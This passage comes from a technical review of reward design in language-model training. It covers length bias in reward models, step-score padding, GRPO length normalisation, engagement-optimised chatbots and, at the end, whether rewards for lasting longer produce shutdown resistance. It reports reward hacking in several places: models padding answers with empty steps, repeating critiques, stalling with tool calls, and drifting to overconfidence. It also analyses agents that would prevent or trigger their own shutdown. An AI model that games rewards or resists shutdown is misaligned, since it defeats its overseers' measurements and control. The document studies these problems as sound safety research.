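where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Suppose α = 0.01 and the preferred response is 200 tokens longer. The length term is then 2, which has the same effect as a lead of 2 in ODIN's length output, so the language model learns less from this comparison. If the preferred response is 200 tokens shorter, the term is −2 and the language model learns more from it. The main difference from ODIN is that the developer chooses α by hand, and the same value applies whether the extra tokens are padding or explanation.

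Other versions of DPO change how it adds up log-probabilities. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms. SamPO normalises this sum per token. SimPO drops the reference model π_ref and uses the average log-probability per token.

### Choosing and labelling responses with a corrected model

A correction can look successful on a fixed set of responses and still fail when a language model produces new ones. A relatively cheap way to check is best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. They compared calibration with removing a direction, which they calculated this time from the longest and shortest responses to other prompts. The win rates show how often a judge preferred the corrected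 model's choices to the original model's, after adjusting for length:

| Reward model | Original correlation | Direction removed | Calibrated | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |
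| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |

These correlations are averages within each prompt. Within prompts, calibration turned a weak preference for length into a preference for brevity in all three Skywork models. Pooling all prompts hides this reversal and shows only that calibration reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037.

Removing a direction worked better overall, but it made AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices worse even though the correlation between its rewards and response length fell almost to zero. A low correlation is therefore not enough to show that a reward model has improved. The longest and shortest responses to a prompt probably differ in content as well as wordiness, so the direction may have included useful information. On mathematics problems, where correctness is easier to check, removing a direction raised average accuracy from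 62.1% to 62.8%, while calibration lowered it to 61.2%.

Shinoda and colleagues went a step further and used corrected reward models to label training data for DPO. For each of about 60,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst of five responses. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B with labels from FsfairX:

| Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length (characters) |
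|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Calibration | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| Neuron editing | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

They conclude that neuron editing avoids the trade-off between the ordinary and length-controlled win rates. It raised both here, but less length bias in the labels cannot explain the gain, because FsfairX chose the longer response 63.2% of the time before the edit and 63.4% after it. In all four combinations of reward model and language model they tested, the simple length penalty had the highest length-controlled win rate but lowered the ordinary win rate. The judge behind the ordinary win rate tends to favour long answers, so the lower figure does not prove the answers were worse.

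FiMi-RM improved both win rates in a similar test. With labels from the corrected model, Qwen2.5-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, compared with 58.9% for ODIN, and its responses became almost a third shorter. But this kind of DPO fixes the labels before training starts, so the language model doesn't generate new responses during training that could reveal what else the reward model overvalues.

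### Reinforcement learning against a corrected score

Chen and colleagues tested ODIN with two reinforcement learning algorithms. They compared language models whose responses had the same average length, to keep the judge's length bias from skewing the result. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best models trained with ODIN always scored higher than the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the latter were also trained with length penalties and limits on the reward. Eight college students compared responses at three matched lengths and preferred those from the ODIN-trained models each time. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall. This is the best evidence for any of these corrections under reinforcement learning, although it comes from one 7-billion-parameter language model.

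Lamparth and colleagues found that a plain length penalty can do serious damage. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times:

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
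| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the decline.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When training can no longer raise the reward through length, it exploits another feature that the reward model overvalues. Confidence is a plausible candidate because expressions of doubt add length and reward models already penalize them. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt to correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

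The experiment does not fully establish this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 15 points. The shorter responses may have left out steps or facts that the language model needed to reach the right answer, which would be ordinary over-correction. The researchers also chose a fixed penalty, so a smaller or better-fitted one might have done less harm.

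A language model penalised for length might also turn to flattery instead. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. In the GRPO experiment, however, the researchers found no significant change in how often the language model gave in to users.

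They also prove that testing a reward model on a fixed set of responses can't rule out substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. The proof uses four starting language models with the same reward model, correction and test data, so the test results are identical. After training, one improves without acquiring another bias, one improves but acquires another bias, one acquires another bias without improving, and one gets worse. The outcomes differ because training builds on what each language model already tends to write. Favouring shorter responses helps if a model's shorter responses leave out padding, but makes the model overconfident if they leave out caveats.

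Tests that check only rankings can also miss a change in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score preserves the rankings but affects training in the same way as halving β, so the language model moves further from its starting point. A correction that spreads out or compresses the scores therefore changes the strength of training as well as its direction.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, including ODIN and the DPO length term. None included enough measurements to show that its correction removed a bias without creating another. In five, including the work that introduced the DPO length term, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported that quality improved after training or selection, but did not track enough other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two starting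 language models, through best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning. They also recommend measuring confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness.

By that standard, ODIN has the strongest support because it improved responses of equal length under reinforcement learning. Its effect on confidence and flattery is unknown. Removing a direction and FiMi-RM are promising, but they have passed only the weaker tests of selection and DPO. Calibration is the hardest to recommend because it reversed the bias within prompts even before training.

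## Length incentives created by summing, averaging and cutting off

Even a reward model with no length bias can lead a language model to write longer or shorter answers, because of how the training program uses its scores. If the program adds up a score for every step of an answer, the reward offset again affects length. Dividing the total by the answer's length, or cutting the answer off at a limit, also affects length.

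### Paying for every reasoning step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually with the probability that the step is correct. Developers use it because a single score for the final answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. But a probability is never negative, so if training adds up the scores, an extra step never lowers the total. Ten steps at 0.7 add up to 7 and five steps at 0.8 add up to 4, so the longer solution gets more reward even though each of its steps scores lower.

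In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a small language model on mathematics problems. The reward combined the step scores with points for a correct final answer. One answer began with five sensible steps, each scoring 0.93 or more, and continued with steps that contained only a word or an emoji. Examples of these scored between 0.12 and 0.20, but the whole answer totalled 146. In their main experiments a correct answer was worth 5 points, so 34 empty steps at 0.15 each would earn more than a correct answer.

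The model solved 24.9% of the test problems before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. With the step scores added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and later passes made it worse.

### The mean, the minimum and the difference

The table applies six ways of combining step scores to three invented solutions:

| | Five steps at 0.8 | Ten steps at 0.7 | Five steps at 0.8, then one step at 0.95 written five times |
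|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.75 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Sum of logarithms | −1.1 | −3.6 | −1.4 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The mean puts the first two solutions in the right order, but a model can raise it by repeating a step that scores well. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a correct solution enough times, the padded solution scored higher than the original, even with a penalty for each step.

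Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that the problem also occurs in training. When they added the share of correct steps to the reward, the language model wrote more steps. If four of five steps are correct, five more trivial ones raise the share from 80% to 90%. They also tried dividing each step's mark by the number of steps K and then subtracting μ, the average mark over all the steps in the group. Before scaling, a solution with no mistakes then gets

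$$K\left(\frac{1}{K} - \mu\right) = 1 - K\mu$$

Each step therefore costs μ, and the model learned to write its whole solution as one step.

Summing logarithms has a similar effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This logarithm is never positive, so every step whose probability is below 1 lowers the total.

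Gao and colleagues propose two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so steps above the threshold get no reward and steps below it get a penalty. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, and gives the last step no reward. The differences cancel as in potential-based shaping, leaving only the first step's score. The sum from any later step onwards is that step's own score, so adding more steps doesn't increase it. In effect, Delta trains the model to maximise each step's score without regard to later step scores, while the reward for the final answer still reaches every step.

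With both Clip and Delta, the small model solved 31.4% of the problems. Across six models, the difference from training on correct answers alone was between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points. The two remedies clearly prevented the damage, but the step scores then added little.

### Why the minimum also fails eventually

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that summing step scores failed even when the reward model could give negative ones. In one wrong solution, three steps of planning scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, for a total of 2.71, and the six steps of working that followed added up to −0.17. The language model could therefore get a higher total by planning without solving the problem, and it learned to do so. The run collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training.

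They then replaced the sum with the minimum, so that each solution was scored by its worst step. The average rose to 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% they got by training on correct answers alone. But adding a step can lower the minimum and can never raise it. If each step has a 10% chance of a low score, a five-step solution avoids low scores 59% of the time and a ten-step solution only 35%.

The minimum may therefore be part of why the model began, at step 270, to write irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, whose score for each step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it. When they supplied the correct answers for a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and the average reached 53.3%.

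Step scores still cause problems in newer work. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, which raised this reward while its final judgements got worse.

*Cliff* (2026) derives a condition for avoiding such padding. Its method gives partial credit to the part of a wrong answer that comes before the first mistake. If A is the credit for a token in a correct answer, λ the fraction of it that a wrong answer receives, and b an amount subtracted from every token, a wrong answer cannot gain by lengthening its valid part when

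$$\lambda A - b \le 0$$

This condition requires that the offset per token not be positive. Since b was only about 0.05, the researchers set λ to zero in their main experiments. They add that the condition is stricter than necessary, because a wrong answer that gets further before its first mistake may deserve more credit.

### Charges for drifting and for not finishing

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also depends on length, because for a whole response it is a sum with one term for each token:

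$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Individual per-token terms in the KL penalty can be negative, but on average they are not. If the average term is d, the penalty for a response of T tokens is about βdT. With β = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 for 100 tokens and 5 for 1,000 tokens. It acts like a negative reward offset wherever the model has drifted from the reference model, but extra tokens add no penalty where the two models agree.

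Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) accidentally isolated this penalty in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* when they trained a model with GRPO on four problems that it never solved. All the answers got the same reward, so comparing them had no effect and only the drift penalty remained. The answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short answers incur a smaller penalty, but this explanation is incomplete, because the model could also have removed the penalty by returning to its original long answers.

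Developers also limit how long an answer can be, and the reward for an unfinished answer affects how long the model keeps reasoning. In their PPO experiments, Fatemi and colleagues gave +1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 if there was no boxed answer. Suppose a guess now would be wrong, but the model has a probability p of finding the answer before the limit. Guessing gives −0.5 and continuing gives p − (1 − p) on average, so continuing is better only if p is above 25%. If unfinished answers also got −0.5, continuing would be better whenever p was above zero.

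### Dividing by the length of the answer

The reward for solving a mathematics problem is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever its length. GRPO can still favour long wrong answers. It samples a group of answers and calculates an advantage for each, which here means how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

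If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and that of each wrong answer is −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it in an answer with a negative one. Standard GRPO first averages over the tokens of each answer, so the weight on a single token is

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where |o_i| is the number of tokens in the answer. In a wrong answer of 100 tokens, each token gets a weight of −0.0058. In a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, it gets −0.00058, so training discourages each token only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger positive weight.

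Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens. They also removed the division by the standard deviation. They show that the resulting method, Dr. GRPO, gives the correct gradient for the expected reward. All five public PPO implementations they examined also divided by response length, although the PPO formula does not.

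They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO and again using Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter, without making the model worse at reasoning. The experiment changed two things at once, but only the division by length treats long and short answers to the same problem differently.

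The direction of the effect depends on the task. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, its shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage. Dividing by length gave the tokens in those lists about ten times the weight of tokens in longer lists, which pushed the model towards listing fewer objects.

### Alternatives to dividing by each answer's length

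Averaging over all the tokens in a group gives every token the same weight. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation* that wrong answers therefore have twice the total weight of correct ones if they are twice as long on average. This can make training unstable. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes the updates noisier.

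Huang and colleagues average over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weight the two averages by the number of answers. At the end of training, this method had the highest average accuracy in three of four combinations of model and data. It led by 2.1 percentage points in one but by only 0.3 in the other two, and leads that small could easily be chance.

The effect of the division also depends on the algorithm. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is modest in GRPO because correct and wrong answers roughly balance. In a variant called GSPO, correct answers dominate the updates, so responses keep getting shorter.

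### Whether the sign of the reward affects length

Fatemi and colleagues dispute the explanation that Liu and colleagues give. They point out that a longer answer has more tokens to add up as well as a larger number to divide by. Their own explanation for PPO starts from the sign of the reward. PPO uses a setting λ, usually 0.95, that determines how far back the credit for the final reward reaches. A token k places before the end receives λ^k of it. If R is the reward minus the program's prediction of it just before the end, and the other prediction errors are small, the average credit per token over T tokens is

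$$\frac{R}{T}\left(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{T-1}\right) = \frac{R}{T}\cdot\frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda}$$

For R = −1, this is −0.20 at 100 tokens and −0.02 at 1,000. A longer answer therefore dilutes the reward, which favours long answers when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive.

This result depends on dividing by T, as does the explanation it is meant to replace. Without the division, the total credit is close to 20R for any answer longer than about 100 tokens. The result also assumes R has the same sign as the reward. On problems where every answer gets −0.5, a program that predicted the reward well would bring R close to zero, and the effect would disappear.

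Fatemi and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on the division. Every answer that finishes contains a token that marks the end. Training on a negative advantage makes that token less likely at that point, so the model is more likely to continue, while a positive advantage makes the model more likely to stop there.

To test the theory, they trained a model with PPO on four problems it always failed, and the loss fell as the answers grew longer. This is weak evidence that the loss drove the growth, because the formula implies the same correlation whatever made the answers longer. In a more useful experiment, they continued training two reasoning models on eight problems from a set that the models could at least sometimes solve. On average across four benchmarks, the smaller model's answers shrank from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens and the larger model's from 5,249 to 3,149, while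 average accuracy rose slightly.

### The case that longer reasoning helps

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, wrote longer and more accurate answers as training went on. Many researchers concluded that it had learned to check and correct its own work, which makes answers longer. The reward can produce this growth without any bias, because training makes longer attempts more common if they solve more problems.

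Liu and colleagues question part of this account. They found that DeepSeek's base model already produced remarks such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. Self-reflection was more common in the finished model, but responses containing it were not necessarily more accurate.

Fatemi and colleagues point out that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. On one benchmark, a small reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens for correct answers and 11,519 for wrong ones. However, harder problems probably need more reasoning and produce more mistakes, so this comparison does not show that shortening an answer would make it more accurate.

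Dividing by length adds growth that doesn't help, but two results suggest that longer reasoning is useful on some problems. With Dr. GRPO, which removes the bias from this division, answers still grew longer as the reward rose. And when Fatemi and colleagues shortened their models' answers, accuracy fell by 2.6 to 3.2 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Average accuracy across their benchmarks rose only because of a large gain on multiple-choice science questions.

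### Explicit length penalties

Long answers are expensive to generate, so many developers penalize length in the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each loses 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens. A correct answer of 12,000 tokens then gets −0.2, while a wrong answer of a few words gets almost 0. The model earns more reward by giving a short wrong answer to any problem that needs more than 10,000 tokens.

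Multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with length avoids this, because a correct answer always gets some reward and a wrong one gets none. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared the two approaches and found that subtracting a length term lowered the task reward at every strength tested, whereas with multiplication the task reward kept improving. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues had found earlier that a subtracted penalty made a model less accurate on factual questions. Another solution is to apply the penalty only to correct answers.

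Some developers reward length when the answer is wrong. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a reward that falls with length for correct answers and rises with length for wrong ones, to encourage the model to explore hard problems more thoroughly. But the model may write more without exploring further. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that a model trained with a length-dependent reward repeated itself on hard questions. Penalising repeated phrases made its reasoning shorter and improved its results.

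### Agents that keep working

An AI agent may take many turns to finish a task, searching or using other software in each. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with rewards for the quality of each turn and for the final result. After 30 updates, the turn reward continued to rise while the reward for the final result fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped without producing a final result.

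The researchers fixed this by reducing the weight of the turn reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained only on results. This small difference mainly shows that the turn reward no longer did harm.

A reward can also favour fewer turns. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model that answers wrongly gets another attempt, and a correct answer on turn t earns a reward of γ^t. With γ = 0.5, a correct answer on the third attempt earns a quarter of the reward for a correct answer on the first. Wrong attempts earn no reward, so the model gains nothing by delaying.

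### Chatbots selected for longer conversations

Some companies want longer conversations. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research pursued this goal with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In the simplest version, a reward model learned from past conversations to predict whether the user would reply to a given message. The program then used best-of-N selection, choosing the reply that the reward model scored highest out of four candidates, so the chatbot itself did not change.

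In one experiment, the company assigned new users to different reward models for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot without a reward model, where retention is the share of users still active on day 30:

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
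| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether users would continue produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Conversation length is therefore an imperfect measure of success, even for a company that wants people to come back. Whether users benefited is less clear, because neither length nor retention measures whether they were glad to have spent the time.

Rewarding conversation length could also favour harmful messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, and over 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may have prompted such messages. But a reward model trained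 to predict whether users continue would learn the correlation whatever its cause, and would then favour such replies.

Companies also optimise for whether users come back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender system whose ideal objective gives a reward of 1 if the user returns or remains active within a set time, and 0 otherwise. The objective is the discounted sum of these rewards, so it is higher when a user stays active for longer. This reward offset is deliberate, and it rewards the system for prolonging the episode, which here is the person's use of the service.

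## Does a reward for lasting longer produce self-preservation?

A recommender system that earns reward for as long as a user stays active has an incentive to keep people using it. That is different from an incentive to keep itself running. "Lasting longer" can refer to at least five kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Longer text | A chatbot pads its answer |
| Longer episodes | An agent circles near the goal instead of reaching it |
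| Avoiding failure within a task | A robot learns not to fall |
| Resisting shutdown by people | An agent prevents its operator from switching it off |
| Valuing existence beyond the episode | An agent gives up reward now so that it will still be running after the episode ends |

Experiments have firmly linked learned rewards to longer text, longer episodes and robots that stay upright. None of these results demonstrates self-preservation, which means behaviour that prevents or delays an agent's own shutdown, replacement or modification. A chatbot that pads its answers runs for a few seconds longer, but we can infer little from this about how it would respond to someone switching it off.

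Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step does not by itself make an agent value existing beyond the episode. The return adds up rewards only until the episode ends, so even an agent that maximised it perfectly would gain nothing from still existing a day later, however large the constant. The exceptions are agents whose task never ends and agents whose training program bootstraps at the cut-off as if the task continued.

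The argument that a reward for lasting longer leads to shutdown resistance has five premises:

1. Each further step brings the agent more reward than ending the episode would.
2. The agent can influence when the episode ends.
3. Training makes behaviour that delays the end more common.
4. This behaviour carries over to shutdown by people.
5. It persists once the system is in use.

The argument needs all five, although an AI system could also come to resist shutdown for other reasons.

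### Death as a reward of zero

There is good evidence that learned rewards can make continuing an episode worth more than ending it. Human trainers almost always praise more than they punish, and the positive form of the reward in adversarial imitation learning is never below zero. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that the sign of the reward can determine whether an agent avoids its own end.

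Martin and colleagues study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of an agent with almost no limits on its intelligence. The probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. For example, after some action it might give one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible one 0.3. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies, because an agent that never receives another observation can never act again. They prove that for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to a 10% chance of entering a state that it can't leave and where every reward is zero, even though nobody wrote that zero into the program.

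Suppose the agent knows how its environment works, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. An action that leads to certain death is worth 0, so the agent avoids it as long as some other action leads to any reward. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, a future that averaged 0.7 per step averages −0.3, while death is still worth 0. Martin and colleagues prove that if every reward is negative, the agent will take an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. An offset has the same effect in the corridor with a goal, but this proof covers a far more general agent.

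They suggest that designers could use this effect for safety, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find a way, ideally before it became dangerous to people. They also acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* discusses a related proposal to give an AI system the primary goal of being turned off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) responds to the objection that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down, and argues that the problem is not so serious. The objection still shows that a negative offset gives an agent an incentive to bring about its own shutdown, rather than making it indifferent to the off switch.

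A positive offset does not guarantee careful self-protection either, because an agent that has survived tends to underestimate danger. Suppose an agent initially considers it equally likely that its environment is safe and that every step carries a 10% risk of death. After it survives ten steps, the probability it assigns to the risky environment falls to 26%, and after 50 steps to about 0.5%. This happens even if the environment is risky, because the agent can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death shrinks to zero in this way, at least for the course of action it is following, though it can still expect death from actions it has never tried. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to a wider class of goals, cites these results.

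Real rewards are rarely all positive or all negative, and an agent whose reward is never negative does not always gain from extra steps. Suppose an agent gets 1 for solving a problem and 0 otherwise. Once it has solved the problem, it gains nothing by continuing. Before then, a shutdown would take away its chance of earning the 1, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown that doesn't come from an offset.

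### Shutdown avoidance without an offset

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that most rewards produce a tendency to avoid shutdown. For example, suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of five states, four rooms and shutdown, each with a different reward. If the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run, it goes to the state with the highest reward, because the rewards it collects on the way don't affect that average. The same five rewards can be assigned to the states in 120 ways, and shutdown has the highest reward in only 24 of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 80%.

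The theorem generalises this count. Among all the ways of reassigning a given set of rewards to states, at least as many favour settling somewhere other than a particular state as favour settling in it. When there are three or more places to settle, the reverse is no longer true in general. The agent can't leave shutdown, so if it does better elsewhere, it has to avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where letting a ghost catch the player leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Most rewards therefore favour staying alive, including rewards that have nothing to do with the game's score.

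In this proof, shutdown has its own reward, and adding a constant (an offset) to the reward for every state, including shutdown, leaves the order unchanged. An offset matters when it changes the other rewards but leaves the reward for shutdown at zero. Suppose the reward for each of the four rooms is a random number between −1 and 1. Shutdown is then the best choice only if all four numbers are negative, which happens one time in 16. If a designer adds 1 to the reward for every room, shutdown is never the best choice, and if the designer subtracts 1, it always is. An offset can strengthen, weaken or reverse a tendency to avoid shutdown that would exist without it, so it is one of several possible causes of shutdown avoidance.

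The theorem describes agents that behave optimally in a finite environment that they can observe completely. Real systems don't behave optimally or observe their environment completely. The theorem also counts every assignment of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues point out that designers try to choose good rewards, so the ones they use are not a random sample. They also conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for this. For example, Pac-Man can avoid the ghosts without gaining power over anyone.

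*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can change the probability that someone presses its shutdown button. Given certain assumptions about its preferences, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent does not object to tampering with the button as such.

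The sign of the reward per step can decide which of these happens. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an operator will press the button, and the agent can lower this to 10% or raise it to 90%. If the button stays unpressed, the agent expects 100 more steps:

| Action | Expected reward at +1 per step | Expected reward at −1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Make pressing less likely | 90 | −90 |
| Leave the button alone | 50 | −50 |
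| Make pressing more likely | 10 | −10 |

Thorstad replies that if an operator urgently asks an agent to stop, continuing is probably more dangerous than the agent thought. An agent that cares about the consequences for people would take this into account, and one that cares about people's wishes would also have a reason to comply with the request itself. This is a good reply for agents with such goals, but an agent whose reward is just +1 per step loses no reward by ignoring the operator, so the reply depends on what else the agent has learned in training. Thorstad also argues mainly against a much stronger claim, that it would be difficult to build competent agents that accept shutdown even when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe.

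### What an agent can influence during training

Ordinary chatbot training scores each response separately, so a model has almost no opportunity to learn that survival increases reward. Knox and colleagues note that this in effect sets the discount factor γ to 0. A reply that keeps a user talking gets no reward for the later turns, unless the reward model predicts whether the user will continue, as Chai Research's did.

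The model controls when each response ends, and a reward model may score longer responses more highly, which is enough to explain longer text. But ending a response doesn't shut the model down, and the same model answers the next user in the same way whether its last answer was long or short.

An agent that works over many turns has more influence over when its episodes end. Rewards for individual turns taught the video-editing agent to keep calling tools, but it was only postponing its own decision to finish. If a program stops every episode after a fixed number of turns, the agent can't delay the end, and training can't reward it for trying. Thorstad considers it reasonable to worry that current training gives AI systems little experience with shutdown requests. Without that experience, a system can't directly learn to resist shutdown, but it also can't learn to accept it.

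### From rewards to habits and goals

Even if an agent could gain by delaying the end, reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent already shows at least occasionally. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour grows under GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem:

$$\Delta\theta = k \cdot p \cdot \bar{A}$$

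Here Δθ is the increase in a behaviour's log-weight from one batch of training, p is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and k is a constant that depends on the training set-up. A behaviour that appears in 20% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 grows by 0.1k, five times as much as one that appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2. A behaviour that never appears doesn't grow, however much reward it would earn.

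Across 318 training runs, the researchers predicted changes in behaviour more accurately when they combined a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward. If a per-turn reward favours delay, their formula implies that training will mostly strengthen common ways of delaying, such as repeated checks and unnecessary tool calls. Agents rarely interfere with a shutdown during ordinary training, so interference would increase slowly or not at all.

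A behaviour can become more common during training even if the reward doesn't favour it. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates a task that an agent can complete in two ways for the same reward. Whichever way the agent tends to use at the start can become more common during training. A model that already talked as if it disliked shutdown might therefore do so more after reinforcement learning, even if no reward depended on its survival.

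A reward also need not become the agent's goal. It strengthens whatever the agent did to earn it, which may produce only a habit. In the corridor at +1 per step, the agent may learn only to stand still in that corridor, without representing the end of the episode, let alone its own existence. Such a habit gives no reason to expect the agent to protect itself from an operator with an off switch.

*Physics of RL* makes the same distinction with the idea of a reward-seeker, a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce one. In the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every situation in training and never represent reward at all.

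The post then uses a mathematical model to study when reward-seeking would win out over separate habits for each task. A general strategy gets practice in every environment, while a habit that works in only one gets practice only there. In simulations, reward-seeking became more likely as the number of different environments grew, provided that it gave some advantage on average and transferred between environments at least as well as the separate habits did. The post warns against taking the details too seriously because the model makes several unrealistic assumptions, such as that improving at a task through ordinary habits doesn't help a reward-seeker with the same task.

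The post adds that the same analysis could apply to other general strategies, such as seeking power as a means to reward. A general tendency to avoid endings could be another. A positive offset in one task would probably teach a narrow habit, but with positive offsets in hundreds of different tasks, an agent would gain more from a strategy that works in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

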